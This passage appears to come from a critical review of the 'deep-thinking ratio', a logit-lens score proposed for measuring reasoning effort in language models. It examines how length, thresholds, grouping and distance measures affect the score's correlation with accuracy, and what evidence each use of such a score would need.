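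The paper's pseudocode may explain the slip. It uses (1 − ρ)L where the definition uses ρL, so in the pseudocode a lower ρ does narrow the region. But with ρ at 0.85, the pseudocode would count every token that settles at layer 2 or later, which includes all four in the example. Ratios of 14–19% fit the written definition much better, so the experiments probably used the definition, and anyone who implements the pseudocode will get a different score.

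### The correlation with accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: two sizes of GPT-OSS at three levels of reasoning effort each, a Llama model trained on R1 outputs, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from the math competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers sampled 25 answers per question, sorted them into five groups by DTR, and correlated the groups' accuracy with their DTR.

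DTR's correlation averaged 0.687 across the 32 combinations of model and test according to the paper's text, or 0.683 according to its table, and it was positive in 30 of them. The best rival measure was self-certainty, which is how far the model's final predictions are from a uniform guess. Its correlation averaged 0.605 and was lower than DTR's in 20 of the 32 combinations.

The correlation between shorter answers and accuracy averaged 0.594, and DTR's advantage over this baseline comes from a single model variant. When GPT-OSS-120B ran at low effort, its longer answers were more accurate on three of the four tests. In the other seven variants, shorter answers were more accurate on every test, and the correlation averaged 0.75 for shortness and 0.67 for DTR. For most of these models, token count predicted accuracy at least as well as DTR, which requires decoding every layer.

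### What five groups can hide

A correlation over five group averages can be close to 1 even if the score is a poor predictor of whether any single answer is correct, because averaging removes most of the variation within each group. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the groups' average scores are evenly spaced, accuracies of 70%, 71%, 72%, 73% and 74% give a correlation of exactly 1, and so do 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

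Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) report results for both groups and single answers in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, using a similar score. Their "collapse depth" is the average layer at which the logit lens first gives one token nearly all the probability. They sampled 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 500 math problems. Accuracy rose from 17% in the group with the lowest scores to 41% in the group with the highest, so a correlation over groups would look strong. But a random correct answer had a higher score than a random wrong one only about 60% of the time, and the rank correlation between score and correctness was about 0.15. DTR could do better on single answers, but Chen and colleagues report only grouped figures for it.

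Groups may also mix easy questions with hard ones. Suppose a model solves easy questions in a few confident lines and writes long, failed attempts at hard ones. If its answers to the easy questions have higher ratios, DTR will correlate with accuracy even if right and wrong answers to the same question have similar ratios. A fair analysis would compare answers within each question.

### Length, repetition and reasoning effort

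Answer length is a likely source of the correlation between DTR and accuracy, because DTR divides by the number of tokens. Chen and colleagues observed in one answer that the token "13" appeared at earlier layers once the model had written it before. If that is typical, repeated text lowers DTR. A model that has lost track of the problem tends to write a long, repetitive answer. Such an answer would usually be wrong and have a low DTR, so DTR would predict accuracy by detecting rambling.

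The two sample answers fit this explanation. Both are attempts at the same AIME problem:

| Answer | Tokens | DTR | Deep-thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 27,724 | 13.9% | about 3,850 |
| Correct | 3,725 | 19.0% | about 710 |

The correct answer has the higher ratio of deep-thinking tokens, but the wrong one contains more than five times as many of them. If each of those tokens took extra effort, the wrong answer took far more effort overall.

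A partial correlation estimates how much of a relationship would remain if every answer had the same length. Write s for the score, a for accuracy and n for the number of tokens. The formula is

r(s, a, with n fixed) = [r(s,a) − r(s,n) · r(n,a)] / √[(1 − r(s,n)²)(1 − r(n,a)²)]

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports two of the three correlations needed to control for answer length when testing TokenProbe, a score that reflects how confident a model is in its tokens. Across five reasoning models, the score's correlation with the accuracy of single answers was 0.20 to 0.37, and its correlation with their length was −0.23 to −0.42. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two correlations were 0.254 and −0.367. If the third correlation, between length and accuracy, were −0.4 for that model, controlling for length would reduce TokenProbe's correlation with accuracy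 to 0.13, so length would account for about half of the original correlation. Chen and colleagues don't report this calculation for DTR.

Results from GPT-OSS conflict most clearly with the idea that the ratio measures effort. Users can set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, which changes the instructions but not the weights. On AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B had its highest ratio at low effort, where its accuracy was lowest.

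Chen and colleagues suggest that higher reasoning settings may shift computation from depth to length. The model would then write more tokens, each needing less revision, which also increases the denominator of the deep-thinking ratio (DTR). They add that DTR might not be comparable between models or between modes of one model.

A larger denominator alone may explain the result. If a 1,000-token answer has 200 deep-thinking tokens, its ratio is 20%. If the model then adds 4,000 tokens of routine checking, 10% of them deep-thinking, the ratio falls to 12%. The first 1,000 tokens are unchanged, and every token still passes through all the layers.

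### A different measure of distance

Chen and colleagues also repeated the test for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort with two other ways of comparing a layer with the last one. One was the KL divergence between the predictions, and the other was the cosine similarity between the internal states. The correlations with accuracy were:

| Distance | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.869 | 0.895 |
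| KL divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |
| Cosine | 0.633 | 0.172 |

When the ratio was measured with KL divergence, a higher ratio went with lower accuracy on AIME 2025. The researchers think this may be because KL divergence is numerically unstable and can become artificially small when an early prediction is spread over many tokens. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their formula. If the final prediction puts all its probability on one token and the early prediction is spread evenly over 200,000 tokens, the KL divergence is 17.6 bits, far above the threshold.

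The threshold is a more likely cause. The researchers used 0.5 for all three measures, but that isn't equally strict for each. When the final prediction is certain, the KL divergence falls to 0.5 bits only once the lens gives the predicted word a probability of 71%, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches 0.5 at 29%. A separate test supports this explanation. When the researchers lowered the Jensen–Shannon threshold to 0.25, which requires a probability of about 58%, the relationship with accuracy weakened on GPQA-Diamond.

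To check this, they could choose a threshold for each measure that classes the same share of tokens as deep. If the sign of the correlation still changed, the cause would be the choice of distance measure. Either way, the correlation depends heavily on how close a prediction must be to the final one before it counts as settled, which would be surprising if late settling were a direct sign of effort.

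### Voting after 50 tokens

The best practical evidence for DTR is a voting method called Think@n. The usual way to improve accuracy by sampling is to generate many answers to a question and take the most common one. Think@n starts 48 answers, computes the DTR of each after only 50 tokens, abandons the lower half and lets the remaining 24 vote. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with a vote of all 48 and with a half chosen by self-certainty:

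| Model and test | All 48 | Half chosen by self-certainty | Half chosen by DTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 73.8 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
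| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

Think@n matched the full vote twice and beat it six times, while generating about half as many tokens. It compares only answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result. Length can't explain it either, because the answers Think@n kept were of average length. A full answer from GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 averages 6,400 tokens, so 24 typical answers and 24 abandoned openings would total about 155,000 tokens, and Think@n used 155,400.

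The margins are small, though. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so GPT-OSS-120B's gain there is less than one question. The baseline is also uncertain, since a second table in the paper gives the full vote 90.0% on the same test. The saving comes from abandoning half the answers, so any rule that abandons half would achieve it. The main comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen half, which might do nearly as well as the full vote.

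Fifty tokens is less than 1% of an average answer. Both sample answers open by setting up the geometry, long before the difficult part. A score taken at that point can't measure the effort the model later puts into the solution, and at best predicts how the answer will turn out.

DTR measured on the first 50 tokens is also a noisy estimate of the ratio for the whole answer. If about 17% of tokens are deep, a 50-token opening contains eight or nine of them. The standard error is about 5 percentage points if the tokens are independent, which is as large as the gap between the right and wrong sample answers. If DTR tracked effort, measuring it over more of each answer should improve the choice of answer, but accuracy on AIME 2025 didn't improve. It was 94.7% with 50 tokens, 92.0% with 100, 92.7% with 500 or 1,000, 92.0% with 2,000 and 94.0% with the whole answer.

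Some openings may lead to better approaches and also happen to contain more late-settling tokens. If so, a simple classifier that reads only the text of the first 50 tokens might choose just as well. Alternatively, the choice may add very little, and most of the accuracy may come from the vote. Taking the vote over a random half of the responses would help tell these explanations apart.

### Four uses and the evidence each needs

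People can use a depth score for four purposes, and they need different evidence:

| Use | What the score must do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking one model's answers | Pick right answers more often than cheaper rules | Tests on new questions against random choice, length and likelihood |
| Comparing inputs | Rise with the number of dependent steps | Controls for word frequency, uncertainty and length; agreement between lenses; problems with a known number of steps |
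| Comparing models | Have the same meaning in each model | The same text run through every model; equally accurate lenses; causal tests that give the same order |
| Measuring effort | Track work that the answer depends on | Causal tests; totals as well as ratios; an independent measure of effort |

**Ranking answers.** Using a depth score to rank answers has reasonable support, since it doesn't matter why the score works as long as it keeps working. Besides the evidence from Think@n, Meng and colleagues used collapse depth to pick one of 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 500 math problems. Depth alone picked the right answer for 63.2% of the problems, less than the 68.4% from picking the likeliest answer. Combining the two scores gave 71.6%, so depth contained some information that likelihood didn't.

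Their main method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and either keeps or rejects the new version. Adding collapse depth to that decision improved accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and test, typically by about 4 points. The researchers don't report the variation between runs, and they note that the 12 results aren't independent. Depth seems most useful for choosing between answers to which the model assigns similar probabilities.

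**Comparing inputs.** A late-settling token, or a high ratio on one kind of problem, does not yet justify concluding that the input needed more reasoning. In the example that Chen and colleagues show, function words often settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late. But Yauw and colleagues found that the deep-thinking tokens in their three models were mostly spaces, punctuation and words like "the".

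These findings may be compatible, because common tokens can make up most of a list of late-settling tokens without being more likely than others to settle late. If 60% of commas and 90% of numbers settle late, ordinary prose will still contain more late-settling commas than late-settling numbers. Researchers should therefore report the share of each word's occurrences that settle late. Better still, they could compare the same word in different places, such as the "13" that appeared at earlier layers on later mentions. This removes the effect of word frequency, but a repeated number is also easier to predict. The comparison should therefore use places where the model's final predictions are equally confident.

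Yauw and colleagues also looked for tokens whose final internal states were unusually closely associated with the correct answer. On average 82% of these were deep-thinking tokens, though for Llama on coding problems only 63% were. They conclude that tokens crucial to reasoning take more computation. But 46–76% of all tokens were classed as deep-thinking, so a random selection would often have come fairly close.

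None of these results has been checked with a second lens. Doing so could change them, because the plain logit lens can place an answer's appearance several layers too late. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) ran a simple check of this kind, repeating a logit-lens analysis with tuned lenses on 100 new prompts, and found no sign that the choice of lens mattered much for its results. For DTR, researchers should also use problems that differ only in the number of dependent steps, like the fixed-length family stories described earlier.

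The evidence is against using a single depth score to compare models. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Yuan-Chao Hu (2026) measured the share of tokens for which a model settled on its final top choice only in the last quarter of its layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in GPT-OSS-20B. But Llama, the only model in the study without further training after pretraining, often repeated itself, and one run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 different ones. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so Llama's low share may reflect the text more than the model. Running identical text through both models would remove this difference.

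Even then, the lens might work better on one model than another, and training can move the settling layer without making the task any harder. Later settling also doesn't consistently accompany better reasoning. Meng and colleagues found that predictions became certain at later layers in models with additional reinforcement learning than in their base versions, and they associate this with stronger reasoning. But in GPT-OSS-120B, the setting with the best accuracy had the lowest ratio. Hu and colleagues got very different estimates of effective depth for a single model when they changed only the definition.

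*Think Deep, Not Just Long* claims in its title that a depth score measures effort, and this claim has the least support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the logit lens as correlational rather than causal, and a score built from it has the same limitation.

Removing the last layers to see whether predictions degrade more for late-settling tokens would be a circular causal test. Removing every layer after layer 30 gives exactly the prediction that the logit lens reads at layer 30, and late-settling tokens are defined as those for which that prediction is far from the final one. A better test would repeat the layer-skipping experiment of Csordás and colleagues separately for late-settling tokens and for others. If late-settling tokens involve several steps of reasoning near the top of the network, the late layers should depend on one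 another more at these tokens.

The original experiment found that late layers depended little on one another at any token. The experiment didn't include GPT-OSS, but this result makes it less likely that a late settling layer reflects a long chain of steps in the late layers.

Other signals of effort have similar limitations. *The Tell-Tale Norm* proposes the length of a model's internal vectors as a sign of "reasoning intensity", and proves that this length sets an upper limit on how strongly certain features linked to reasoning can be active. A long vector therefore doesn't show that those features are strongly active. Vectors also tend to get longer in later layers, whatever the model is doing.

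An independent measure of effort would help. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared how much five reasoning models wrote about a set of puzzles with how long people took to respond to them. The models tended to write more about puzzles that took people longer, though the rank correlations were modest (0.16 to 0.30). DTR lacks evidence of this kind. If DTR measures effort better than length does, it should predict human response times more accurately, and it should still help predict them among puzzles on which the model wrote equally long answers.
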